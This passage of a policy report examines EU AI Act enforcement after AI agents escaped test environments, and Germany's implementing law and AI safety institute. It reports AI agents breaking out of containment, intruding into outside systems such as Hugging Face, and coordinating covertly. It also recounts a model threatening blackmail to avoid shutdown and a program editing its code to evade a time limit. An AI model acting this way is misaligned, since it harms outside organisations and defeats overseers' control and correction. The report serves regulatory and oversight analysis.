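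It is less clear who suffered damage. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and found no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages affected, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the incident had affected customers in the EU. Whether it did matters because the Commission bases its jurisdiction partly on effects in Europe.

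Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs. On 30 July it disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission. A configuration error at its testing partner Irregular had given the models real internet access when they should have been in a simulation, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had broken out of a closed environment.

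On 9 October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen also cited incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models. The agents had attacked European, Australian and American websites, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

The known victims are a limited number of identifiable organisations, so most of the damage so far is individual harm. The systemic concern is that several laboratories lost track of their agents within a few months, and that hundreds of agents could act together without being instructed to. As signatories of the Code of Practice, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to examining loss of control and cyber offence.

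### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the company is based. According to the definitions reproduced by AGORA, placing a model on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. Until then, the exemption in Article 2(8) applies, and Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for research or development before its release.

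Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. The Act's wording supports him on OpenAI's unreleased model. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for its intended purpose or using it for that purpose. Nobody had supplied the model to customers, and breaking into Hugging Face was not the model's intended purpose.

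His argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already selling that model in the Union in July, the test came after its release, and Article 2(8) does not cover the test. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a special version without safeguards. But the Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, and removing a filter does not make a new model. Sol and the unreleased model carried out the attack together, so the Commission would still have to show what Sol contributed. A similar problem arises with Anthropic. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the tests went back to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, so the AI Office would have to establish which of them were on sale at the time.

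The Commission has also relied on a broader argument. An official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good reason to want the power but a weak argument that the Act already grants it, because the exemption depends on whether the model was on the market, and a model that was never offered for sale can still damage companies in that market.

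The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. OpenAI was trying to keep its models inside the laboratory. Anthropic's models had access to real systems from the start, so its tests fit this definition somewhat better, but Anthropic did not intend that either. The Act does not settle whether the developer's intention is decisive. A court could hold that it is. It could also hold that lawmakers exempted testing because they assumed it would not endanger outsiders, so a test against real companies loses the exemption whatever the developer intended.

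The Commission could also rely on the duty in Article 55 to assess risks from a model's development. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the Commission's plans as saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then focus on how the company prepared for the test rather than on the attack. This argument is strong for models already on the market, but the same exemption is an obstacle for unreleased ones. The Commission can still ask signatories of the Code whether they began assessing risks during training, as they promised.

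### Did the companies have to report the incidents?

Article 55 requires providers of *models* to report serious incidents, but Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*. This mismatch causes little trouble with agents, since a model connected to tools and working on a task is a system in any ordinary sense. It would matter more if a laboratory discovered a dangerous fault in a model that nobody had yet built into a system.

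The harm requirement is a bigger obstacle, because Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity breaches. It does cover the other harms for which the Code sets deadlines, from deaths to serious harm to property.

Nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face, and a website for sharing models is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. If the agents reached personal data, the attack may have led to a breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The Act leaves open whether an intrusion into a company's servers is serious harm to property. The Code avoids these difficulties by listing cybersecurity breaches as a separate category, but it cannot extend the statutory duty.

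*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require reports of future ones. This is a serious weakness, because the reporting duty depends on harm that has already occurred, while the systemic-risk rules are meant to find dangers before they cause harm. If a few hundred agents left a test and spent a week on the internet without damaging anything, a supervisor could learn a great deal about loss of control from the incident, but Article 3(49) probably would not oblige the company to report it.

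One such dispute has already arisen over OpenAI's agents, which had reportedly used RubyGems, a platform for software developers, to communicate with each other before the attack on Hugging Face. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report on this (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the law does not make clear how serious an incident has to be to require a report.

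Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of the main incidents before going public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). But providers can report only what they know about. In November Virkkunen said that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The Act does not oblige the company under attack to inform the AI Office. Article 55 requires providers to report to national authorities only "where appropriate", and does not specify which authorities they must tell when an attack affects customers in several countries.

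### The Commission's requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had demanded information from leading developers on security, safety and copyright, but she did not name them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, a few days after Euractiv's report, and describes two sets. In the first, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

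Virkkunen later said that the security questions included whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Euronews.

Mondaq describes requests under Article 91 as legally binding and warns that a company can be fined for ignoring one. According to Hardwareluxx, the Commission distinguishes simple requests from requests by formal decision and has not disclosed which kind it sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. Mondaq places that distinction in the rules for AI systems, under which companies need not answer a simple request but must not give a misleading answer. For models, Article 101 allows fines both for misleading answers and for failing to answer.

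On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions, this time about the incidents themselves. Virkkunen said that the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked an overall picture. According to a Commission spokesperson quoted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. KultureGeek reports that the answers arrived on 24 November.

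In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. At that point it had not fined anyone or announced a formal finding that either company had broken the Act.

Any fine would also be harder to defend because the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three cases came before the Commission's power to fine began. A court might well refuse to let the Commission punish conduct that had ended before then. The Commission would have a stronger case if a failure continued into August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the company had not corrected, or if a company gave a misleading answer to one of its requests.

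### Calls for tougher enforcement

Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. In an open letter to the heads of government, which Uuk summarises, they argue that the latest models have acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities and that AI systems have already attacked European computer systems. Others, including the German member of the European Parliament Lukas Sieper and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them.

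The letter's best argument is that the EU should build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties in the Act depend on what companies declare about themselves. The summer's events support this. OpenAI believed its test environment was highly isolated, and Anthropic found its three cases only when it searched old records. Both companies could have answered a questionnaire honestly in June and still given the AI Office false reassurance.

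According to Euronews, members of the scientific panel told Virkkunen in October that leading laboratories were investing in ever more powerful models while their security and safety practices remained inadequate, and that many incidents might go unreported.

It is uncertain whether the AI Office can do this work. When it opened in 2024, the Commission planned for about 100 people, 20 transferred from within the Commission and 80 national experts or contract staff, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Birou pentru Inteligență Artificială inaugurat la Bruxelles*. This number gives little indication of how many can test a frontier model, and the office also has to deal with copyright summaries, guidelines and now a growing group of AI systems. The Commission has put out a tender for outside help with evaluating agents, but it described its regulatory thinking about them as "only preliminary" on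 its help page for companies.

Testing a dangerous model requires secure facilities as well as staff. In July the Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic over how to test its Mythos model without endangering essential infrastructure or revealing sensitive information to the company. Anthropic had already given access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access, but it still needs a safe place to run the tests. In September it said it was building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until they are ready, it will depend heavily on outside experts and the companies' equipment.

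A staff shortage is a reason for the AI Office to choose cases carefully, and it could sensibly start with two companies that have admitted the basic facts. The objection about jurisdiction is harder to answer, because if the Commission fines OpenAI over the unreleased model and loses in court, the ruling will help establish that the most dangerous stage of a model's lifecycle lies outside the Act. A narrower case about models already on sale would be easier to win.

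Political pressure may also play a part. Bloomberg expects the proceedings to increase tension with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. The Commission has pursued such cases before, fining Google 890 million euros under the Digital Markets Act in July.

The Commission's most severe measure under the Act, taking a model off the European market, would do little to prevent incidents like these. OpenAI could go on testing the model in California, and an agent that escaped from there could still reach a server in Frankfurt. To get better containment, the Commission would have to order the company to reduce the risk, or accept commitments that the company offers to avoid such an order. Under Article 93, the Commission can issue the order only after evaluating the model.

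## Germany's implementing law and its AI safety institute

Only the AI Office enforces Article 55, so German authorities cannot fine the provider of a general-purpose model for breaching it. But Germany decides which of its own authorities supervise AI systems, how they work together and how many staff they have. It can also study frontier models, as long as it does not claim the AI Office's powers. In the summer of 2026, the Bundestag passed a law on this supervision, and the federal government founded an institute to assess the most capable models without regulating them.

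### A law for AI systems

The AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. The German cabinet adopted its draft law only on 11 February 2026 (Gleiss Lutz, *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June. The Bundesrat, in which the governments of the 16 states (*Länder*) sit, consented on 10 July, and an attempt to send the law to the mediation committee failed (Pappelbaum, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*, 2026). The law was published on 28 July and took effect the next day (Simmons & Simmons, *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, 2026), four days before the Commission gained the power to fine providers of models.

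Section 1 of Germany's implementing law (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026) limits the law to AI systems. The digital committee's report on the bill (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, 2026) lists the chapters of the AI Act that German authorities supervise. These chapters cover prohibited practices, high-risk systems, transparency, and monitoring after a system's release. The list omits Chapter V, which contains the rules for general-purpose models.

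The Federal Network Agency (*Bundesnetzagentur*), which also regulates electricity, gas and telecommunications networks, supervises AI systems by default, though the law assigns quite a few to other bodies.

| Kind of AI system | Supervisor in Germany |
|---|---|
| Most systems, including hiring tools | Federal Network Agency |
| Systems connected with regulated products such as medical devices and toys | The authority that already supervises the product |
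| Systems that banks, insurers and similar firms use directly in regulated financial business | Usually BaFin, the federal financial supervisor |
| High-risk systems for law enforcement, border control, the courts and elections | An independent chamber within the Federal Network Agency |
| Systems of the Länder's public bodies, and media companies' systems for journalism or advertising | Authorities under state law |

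The Bundesrat wanted the Federal Network Agency to take over the product cases too, according to the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026), but the final law leaves them with the product authorities. The exception for the Länder is large because most German police officers work for a state. If a state police force uses a high-risk system, a state authority supervises it instead of the independent chamber.

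The law creates a coordination and competence centre at the Federal Network Agency. The centre gives other authorities expert help with complex decisions on request, offers training, and tries to get them to answer legal questions consistently. It can set up a joint committee of federal and state authorities to discuss actual cases. The market surveillance authorities must also involve the data protection authorities, the Federal Cartel Office and, for the time being, the cybersecurity agency BSI when a case concerns their work. These authorities may even exchange trade secrets where their tasks strictly require it.

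Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, called the agency's central role a pragmatic step but warned that Germany could get 16 different interpretations of the Act, and asked for binding mechanisms to prevent this. The joint committee offers only a non-binding exchange, so Bitkom's worry is reasonable, at least for the systems that state authorities supervise.

### What happens when the fault is in the model

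A rejected applicant who thinks the Munich company's hiring tool discriminates can complain to the Federal Network Agency, which runs a central complaints office and is itself responsible for recruitment software. Once the high-risk rules apply, the agency can demand the tool's documentation, enter the company's premises during business hours and examine the tool remotely through a programming interface. An employer that refuses to explain the tool's part in a rejection risks a fine of up to 50,000 euros under the German law. The agency also imposes the AI Act's much higher fines for breaches of the rules on systems, though never on public bodies.

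If the agency finds that the bias comes from the model inside the tool, it can still act against the Munich company, but it needs the AI Office to make the model's developer evaluate or correct the model.

The German law sets out no procedure for referring a model to the AI Office. It makes the Federal Network Agency the national contact point, which receives submissions from the AI Office and passes them to the responsible German authority. The law does regulate how authorities notify the Commission of *systems* that break the rules beyond Germany's borders. These notifications go through the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which is an unusual choice for hiring tools and even more so for systems involving a frontier model.

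The agency therefore has to rely on the AI Act. Under Article 88, it can ask the Commission to use its powers over the model if this is necessary and proportionate for the agency's own work. Under Article 75, as adopted in 2024, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it cannot get information about the underlying model. The AI Office then has to supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. Neither article obliges the AI Office to open a case against the developer.

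Since the AI Act applies directly, the agency can use both routes without a clause in German law, but it has no routine for doing so. Staff handling a complaint about one product have to recognise that the cause may lie in a model used by hundreds of other products, and then decide to write to the Commission. The coordination centre would be the natural place to do this. German authorities can also consult experts from the Act's scientific panel. The panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, so these experts may pass on what they learn.

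A single complaint would rarely reveal the problem of the ten employers. The Greens proposed something close to a remedy in a resolution they put to the digital committee. They asked the government to ensure that all complaints were analysed systematically, so that authorities could spot patterns and "potential systemic risks" within the meaning of the AI Act early. The CDU/CSU, the SPD and the AfD voted the resolution down, while the Greens and the Left voted for it. It contained 21 demands, many of them on other subjects such as video surveillance, so the vote is weak evidence of what the majority thought of this one.

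The proposal had its own weakness. If the shared hiring model were old and modest, the AI Office might have no duty under Article 55 to enforce. The Federal Network Agency would still have learned that it was dealing with one fault rather than ten. The law allows the agency to carry out studies, so it can analyse complaints in this way on its own initiative.

A late addition to the law has a similar gap. The agency will keep a non-public register of high-risk systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. Companies that sell these systems must register them, but the only operators that must do so are federal bodies. The register will therefore show which systems are on sale but not how many private utilities have bought the same one, which an official looking for common exposure would want to know.

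### The committee vote and the groups' reasons

The digital committee voted on the bill on 10 June, the day before the plenary passed it. The governing CDU/CSU and SPD voted in favour, the AfD and the Greens voted against, and the Left abstained.

According to the Bundestag report, the CDU/CSU said that the law pooled expertise and used existing structures instead of creating new bureaucracy. It also praised the regulatory sandbox, in which start-ups can test products under supervision before selling them. The SPD pointed to changes the two groups had made during the deliberations, including a first review of the new structure after 18 months and regular involvement of civil society and researchers.

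The AfD called the structure bureaucratic bloat. It cited an extra 49 million euros a year in costs, 43 new posts at the Federal Network Agency and responsibilities spread over six federal authorities and 16 in the Länder. It also said that the federal government was refusing to compensate the Länder. The Greens voted against the bill because they found supervision too weak. They complained of a lack of resources, clear responsibilities and truly independent control, and said that the coalition's short-notice amendment took too little account of the experts' advice from the March hearing.

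The Left welcomed the overdue authorities but objected to the independent chamber for AI systems used by police, border authorities and courts. The chamber's three members are the president and two vice-presidents of the Federal Network Agency. The law forbids them to take instructions on the chamber's work, and staff working for the chamber answer only to its members. The Left doubted that this satisfies the AI Act. The doubt is reasonable, because the same three people also run the rest of the agency, which does not have this independence in all its work.

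None of the groups' recorded statements dealt with general-purpose models, understandably, since the law does not cover them. The Bundestag's main decision on the AI Act in 2026 therefore settled almost nothing about systemic risk.

The accompanying resolution did not change this. The adopted text, reproduced in the Bundesrat's *Beschluss des Deutschen Bundestages* (2026), calls on the government to check regularly whether the Federal Network Agency's advice to companies is efficient, effective and practical. The agency is to develop indicators for these checks, which must stay within the existing budget. The resolution also supports the aim of a single point of contact for companies and provides for the digital committee to consult outside experts on the Act twice a year. These consultations are the part most likely to matter for frontier AI, because members can raise developments since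 the previous one. In the committee, the coalition had voted for the resolution, the Left had voted against it, and the AfD and the Greens had abstained.

### The founding of AISI Deutschland

On 8 June, three days before the law passed, Germany's National Security Council decided to set up an AI safety institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) traces the decision to a commitment Germany made at the Seoul summit in 2024. The more immediate reason was Anthropic's Mythos model, which had found security holes that had gone unnoticed in some programs for decades. The German government at first had no access to the model, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. The British AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the model's release (CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own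 AI Safety Institute?*).

Digital minister Karsten Wildberger (CDU) followed the example of the British institute and promised world-class experts who would test new AI models quickly and advise the government. A small core team was already at work in early August. The interior and digital ministries announced the start of *AISI Deutschland* on 31 August without a ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*.

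For now the institute is "virtual", meaning it uses the staff and structures of two existing agencies. The BSI handles *security*, the protection of AI systems and their data against attack and misuse. The Federal Network Agency handles *safety*, which concerns unintended errors. dpa-AFX gives two examples of such errors: a self-driving car that detects an obstacle too late and a medical program that misses a tumour.

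Those cases harm individuals, and product authorities already deal with them. The Hugging Face break-in by AI agents falls under both halves of the division. It was an unintended error, which would be a matter for the Federal Network Agency, and also a cyberattack, which would be a matter for the BSI. In practice the BSI examined it. Loss of control will keep producing such cases, so the two halves of the institute cannot sensibly work separately.

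Pralle and colleagues consider the institute's scope the most important open question about it. The Security Council's decision seems to concern mainly cybersecurity, but the ministries have announced a second phase with more subjects and more capacity. The institute is also meant to assess the opportunities of AI and share security-relevant findings with companies and civil society.

### Staff, money and access in December 2026

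The launch announcement, as reported, included no director, staff number or budget, and no public staff or budget figures are known from the months up to December 2026. Two numbers from the same period are easily mistaken for the institute's resources. The 43 posts the AfD cited are for supervision under the implementing law. The 250 million euros in mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*, a report on two government answers to parliamentary questions, is the maximum value of a contract for secure AI platforms in public administration.

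The institute's share of the federal budget is hard to find. In November, netzpolitik.org's *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben* reported that only three of more than 80 items in the digital ministry's section have AI in their description. The think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found items worth about 800 million euros with a clear connection to AI in the 2026 core budget, but could attribute only some 125 million unambiguously to AI. Money for a virtual institute inside two agencies could easily go unnoticed in such figures. This makes it difficult for members of the Bundestag, which decides on the budget, to judge whether the institute is large enough.

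Access to models remains limited. At the end of October the BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had not tested it. The government planned to expand the institute as an independent evaluator of powerful AI, according to mobiFlip, but had no plans for a separate report on the overall risks of generative AI. The institute's permanent location was undecided. Tech Policy Press's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* lists Berlin, Munich, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken as contenders, and says the mandate matters far more than the city.

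### Bitkom's design: research without powers

In *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, a position paper written before the institute began work, Bitkom asks for an institute that only does research and writes situation reports for the government. It would test frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. Bitkom calls these "systemic" effects on national security and sovereignty. The list nearly matches the four specified risks in the Code of Practice. Bitkom rules out regulatory powers and does not want the institute to deal with employment, consumer protection, data protection or AI ethics.

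Bitkom wants at least 100 million euros for the institute's first two years and at least 75 million a year after that, about the level of the British institute, which has more than 250 staff. The government would release the money in stages, and only if the institute hired leading researchers. The institute could offer competitive salaries if it were a limited company (GmbH) owned by the federal government and exempt from the rule that publicly funded bodies may not pay better than the federal administration.

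Even without legal powers, such an institute could learn a good deal. It could test released models through their ordinary interfaces, as anyone can, but would need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model or one without safeguards. Bitkom argues that developers give the British institute this access voluntarily because they benefit from its expertise. Each signatory to the Code sets its own risk tiers, and the Code does not ensure that these are comparable. By testing several companies' models with the same methods, an institute could show whether one company rates a risk as "moderate" that another would rate as "unacceptable".

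But a developer that can refuse access can also set the terms. It can choose which version the institute tests, allow three days when the testers need twenty, or stop cooperating after a damaging report. The institute would then have an incentive to phrase its findings gently. The British institute has also been at work since 2023, so a company may see little reason to repeat the same tests with a new German one.

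Bitkom has an interest in this design. It represents more than 2,300 companies, including nearly all the large international ones. It would rather have an institute that helps its members than one that can give them orders. Developers would get expert testing at public expense and could decline it without losing anything. The excluded subjects are also those most likely to create problems for the many members that build AI into products or use it on their staff. Under the mandate Bitkom proposes, the institute would not examine discrimination in hiring even if every employer in Germany used the same model.

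But self-interest explains only part of the proposal. KIRA, a non-profit centre that studies AI risks, also lobbies for a non-regulatory scientific institute in the form of a federally owned GmbH (Lobbyregister, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). KIRA wants threats to national security to be detected early. A narrow institute with first-rate staff may well find more than a broad one with weaker staff.

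Researchers from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want a wider mandate that includes privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in employment, health care, public services and law enforcement, according to Tech Policy Press. This would bring the ten employers within the institute's remit, but it would also increase the overlap with existing bodies. Kevin Baum of DFKI, who helped develop a detailed concept for a German institute, warns against simply building another centre and fragmenting the field further.

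### Advice or independent testing

Like Bitkom's proposal, the government's version gives the institute no regulatory powers. The government describes a team that assesses models, advises ministries, strengthens the country's defences and works with partner institutes abroad. Pralle and colleagues note that the BSI has said the institute is not designed for regulation or market surveillance. Unlike the company Bitkom proposed, however, the institute currently consists of two authorities, one of which supervises AI systems.

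Interest groups fear that developers will hesitate to share secrets with a regulator. This fear is somewhat exaggerated for frontier developers such as OpenAI. The Federal Network Agency does not supervise general-purpose models, and since the Digital Omnibus the AI Office has also supervised most systems that a developer builds on its own model. OpenAI might worry more that the institute would pass its findings on to the AI Office, with which it is already in contact. Moving the institute into a GmbH would create a different problem, because the clause that lets German authorities share trade secrets does not mention such a company.

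The Greens put more weight on independence and on duties for companies. Their June resolution asked the government to examine whether a body independent of the state could supervise all the EU's digital laws. In September their parliamentary manager Irene Mihalic said that private companies in a race worth billions should not be left to deal with the risks alone, according to dpa-AFX's *Grüne sehen große Defizite bei KI-Regulierung in Deutschland*. An independent testing body would address both concerns, provided it could choose which models to test and publish the results without needing permission from a minister or a developer.

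Even an independent institute would need a law to demand access to a laboratory, and Germany has limited room to pass one. A law that let a German body force developers to prove compliance with Article 55 would intrude on the AI Office's exclusive powers. The Bundestag could argue more convincingly for a narrow right of access to protect national security, which the AI Act leaves to the member states. But a right to test a model held on servers in California would be difficult to enforce, and a developer might respond by keeping the model out of Germany.

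Presse Augsburg's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit* reported in October that BSI president Claudia Plattner, whose agency supplies half of the institute's core, also wanted binding rules for AI agents and a body to check that companies follow them. The institute could still be purely scientific if another authority did the checking. For general-purpose models, that authority would have to be the AI Office, which has the legal powers but is short of the testing capacity that a well-staffed German institute could provide.

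The arrangement would work best for models already on the market. If the institute found that one of them helped novices build weapons, it could inform the AI Office, which could run its own evaluation and order changes. If a developer let the institute test an unreleased model and the model escaped from the test environment, the institute could warn the company, the government and the operators of vulnerable networks. But no German authority could order the developer to stop, and the AI Office's power to do so before release is disputed.

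## Bundestag questions, motions and reports from 2025 to mid-2026

Apart from the implementing law, the Bundestag dealt with the dangers of AI in questions, motions and a research report from the summer of 2025 onwards. The AfD asked about models that resist being switched off. The Left wanted to prevent discrimination, and the Greens worried about AI agents and dependence on American suppliers. Parliament's technology assessment office studied whether AI makes it easier to build biological weapons. The word *systemisch* (systemic) appears in the government's answer to the AfD and in the legal chapter of the biological weapons report, but in none of the three opposition groups' texts discussed here.

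### The AfD's questions on autonomous behaviour

*Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (Jünger, Rupp and colleagues, 2025) is a minor interpellation from the AfD containing 30 questions to the federal government (printed paper 21/823, 9 July 2025). It warns of "fundamental risks" (*fundamentale Risiken*) and "autonomous behaviour" (*autonomes Verhalten*) in AI systems. Two press reports prompted it.

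One described tests of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May 2025. The model threatened to publish private information about a fictional employee to prevent its shutdown, and it acted to protect itself in 84 per cent of the scenarios. The other described the AI Scientist, a research program from the Japanese company Sakana AI. During an experiment, the program changed its source code to get around a time limit and then restarted itself.

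Both results deserved a parliamentary question, but the AfD concluded more from them than they support. Anthropic had staged the blackmail situation as a test, so the 84 per cent does not measure how often such a situation arises in ordinary use. Sakana's program edited the instructions that ran it but did not retrain the language models inside it, which came from other companies. The AfD called this "self-modification" and saw a new level of autonomy. A programmer can prevent the program from changing its time limit by setting the limit somewhere the program has no permission to edit.

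Jünger and colleagues wrote that systems of this kind typically belong in the AI Act's high-risk class or even among its prohibited practices. They misread the Act, because both categories depend mainly on a system's purpose. For example, an agent that only sorts photos falls into neither, even if it rewrites its own code. The rules on models with systemic risk fit much better, since Recital 110 and the Code of Practice, which was published the day after the AfD's questions, both cover loss of control.

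### What the government answered

The government's reply, *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (Bundesregierung 2025, printed paper 21/968 of 22 July), relied on the AI Act's systemic-risk rules. The AfD had asked whether the government was considering a moratorium on AI that might modify itself. The government answered this together with three other questions by describing the Act's duties for general-purpose models, including the additional rules for those with a "systemic risk" (*systemisches Risiko*). It said that it planned no national rules for these models, which the AI Office supervises.

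The AfD also asked whether independent ethics commissions would analyse the risks of a new model before the authorities licensed it. The government replied that general-purpose models need no licence. Providers have to notify the Commission of models with systemic risk, and the Code of Practice provides for outside evaluations. The government's reply described the law more accurately than the AfD's classification did, but, like Carey, it wrongly described the threshold of 10²⁵ as operations per second.

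The government had no further information about the Claude tests that had prompted the questions, and its answer did not discuss whether Claude Opus 4 belonged in the systemic-risk category. If the model did belong there, Anthropic would still have had until August 2027 to comply, because Claude Opus 4 was already on the market.

The AfD asked about compulsory "sandboxing" of experimental systems to stop autonomous functions from spreading out of control. It evidently meant a sealed test environment, like the one from which OpenAI's agents escaped a year later. The government did not address this and answered instead that the AI Act regulates *Reallabore*, the regulatory sandboxes in which companies try out products under an authority's supervision.

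The government also funds AI projects. Asked what it requires of these projects to prevent self-modifying behaviour, it said most of them count as research and development and fall under the Act's exceptions. It spent about 9.4 million euros in 2023 and 7.9 million in 2024 on interdisciplinary research into safe and ethical AI. Five university AI centres, which also do such research, receive another 50 million euros a year between them.

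### The Left's motion on societal risks

In the Left's motion *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (printed paper 21/4758, 17 March 2026), Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2026) called on the Bundestag to take the "societal risks" (*gesellschaftliche Risiken*) of AI applications seriously. The motion deals mainly with discrimination. The Left argues that AI applications absorb the prejudices in their training data and usually amplify them, and cites the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the authorities unlawfully reclaimed money from people whose names they did not identify as Dutch. The motion also covers job losses, surveillance at work, badly paid data labelling in the global South and the electricity consumption of generative AI.

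Much of it concerns the federal administration. Citing an earlier government answer, the Left complained that federal bodies had consistently rated their AI applications, including chatbots, as low or minimal risk, although the AI Act required a higher class, and had left some applications unclassified. It also opposed a proposal by a government commission on the welfare state to use AI in discretionary decisions. A court can review such a decision only if the authority can explain how it was reached, and the Left argued that nobody can explain an AI system's result in this way.

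The motion contains 11 demands. It calls on the government to assess every AI application in the federal administration, publish the results in a register and use no application that carries a danger of racist, sexist or ableist discrimination. It also calls on the government to oppose the Digital Omnibus in Brussels and press for stricter rules, including a ban on AI that monitors employees' performance. The demand on partly autonomous decisions in sensitive areas lacks a verb in the preliminary print, but the motion's stated reasons suggest that the Left wanted to keep AI out of them.

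Two of the demands are hard to reconcile. Lemke and colleagues argue that developers can hardly keep bias out of language models because the models need so much real-world data. If so, a ban on every application that risks discrimination would remove all language models from the federal administration. Yet the motion also describes generative AI as reasonable for translation and transcription. A rule based on how much harm a biased output could do would be easier to apply.

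### Widespread harm from simple software

The Dutch scandal brought down the country's government in January 2021, nearly two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and did not involve a frontier model.

Suppose an authority uses a simple scoring program to look for fraud among a million honest benefit claims, 100,000 of them from people with foreign names. The program wrongly flags 3 per cent of the claims from this minority and 1 per cent of the rest. That is 3,000 + 9,000 = 12,000 wrongly flagged claims, an error rate of 1.2 per cent, which an auditor might accept. But the minority accounts for a quarter of the errors while making only a tenth of the claims. A program that just adds up points for listed characteristics could produce this disparity, and so could clerks following a written instruction.

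One faulty program is enough to harm thousands of people because the state has a monopoly. A rejected job applicant can try other employers, but a benefit claimant has only one authority to apply to.

This kind of harm would meet only part of the definition in Article 3(65), since it affects fundamental rights on a large scale. The scoring program is not a general-purpose model, its fault stays within one authority instead of spreading along a value chain, and the harm does not require advanced capabilities. Electricity consumption is closer to a frontier problem, because the largest models take the most power to train, but that harm results from the amount of computation rather than the models' capabilities.

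The AI Act treats such programs as high-risk, a class that includes systems that decide on public benefits. The Omnibus has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so the Left was right to see it as a threat to this part of the law.

### The committee's objections

On 10 June 2026 the digital committee recommended that the Bundestag reject the Left's motion. According to the Bundestag's *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (2026), printed paper 21/6406, the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the AfD voted for the recommendation, and the Greens and the Left voted against it. The economic affairs and culture committees also recommended rejection.

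The CDU/CSU thanked the government for its work on the Omnibus, which the Left wanted to stop. The AfD said the motion would slow down competition, innovation and efficiency. A year earlier, the AfD had asked about a moratorium and compulsory licences, though it may not have supported either measure. A party can also fear highly autonomous AI while welcoming ordinary applications, but the AfD did not distinguish between the two in its recorded statement.

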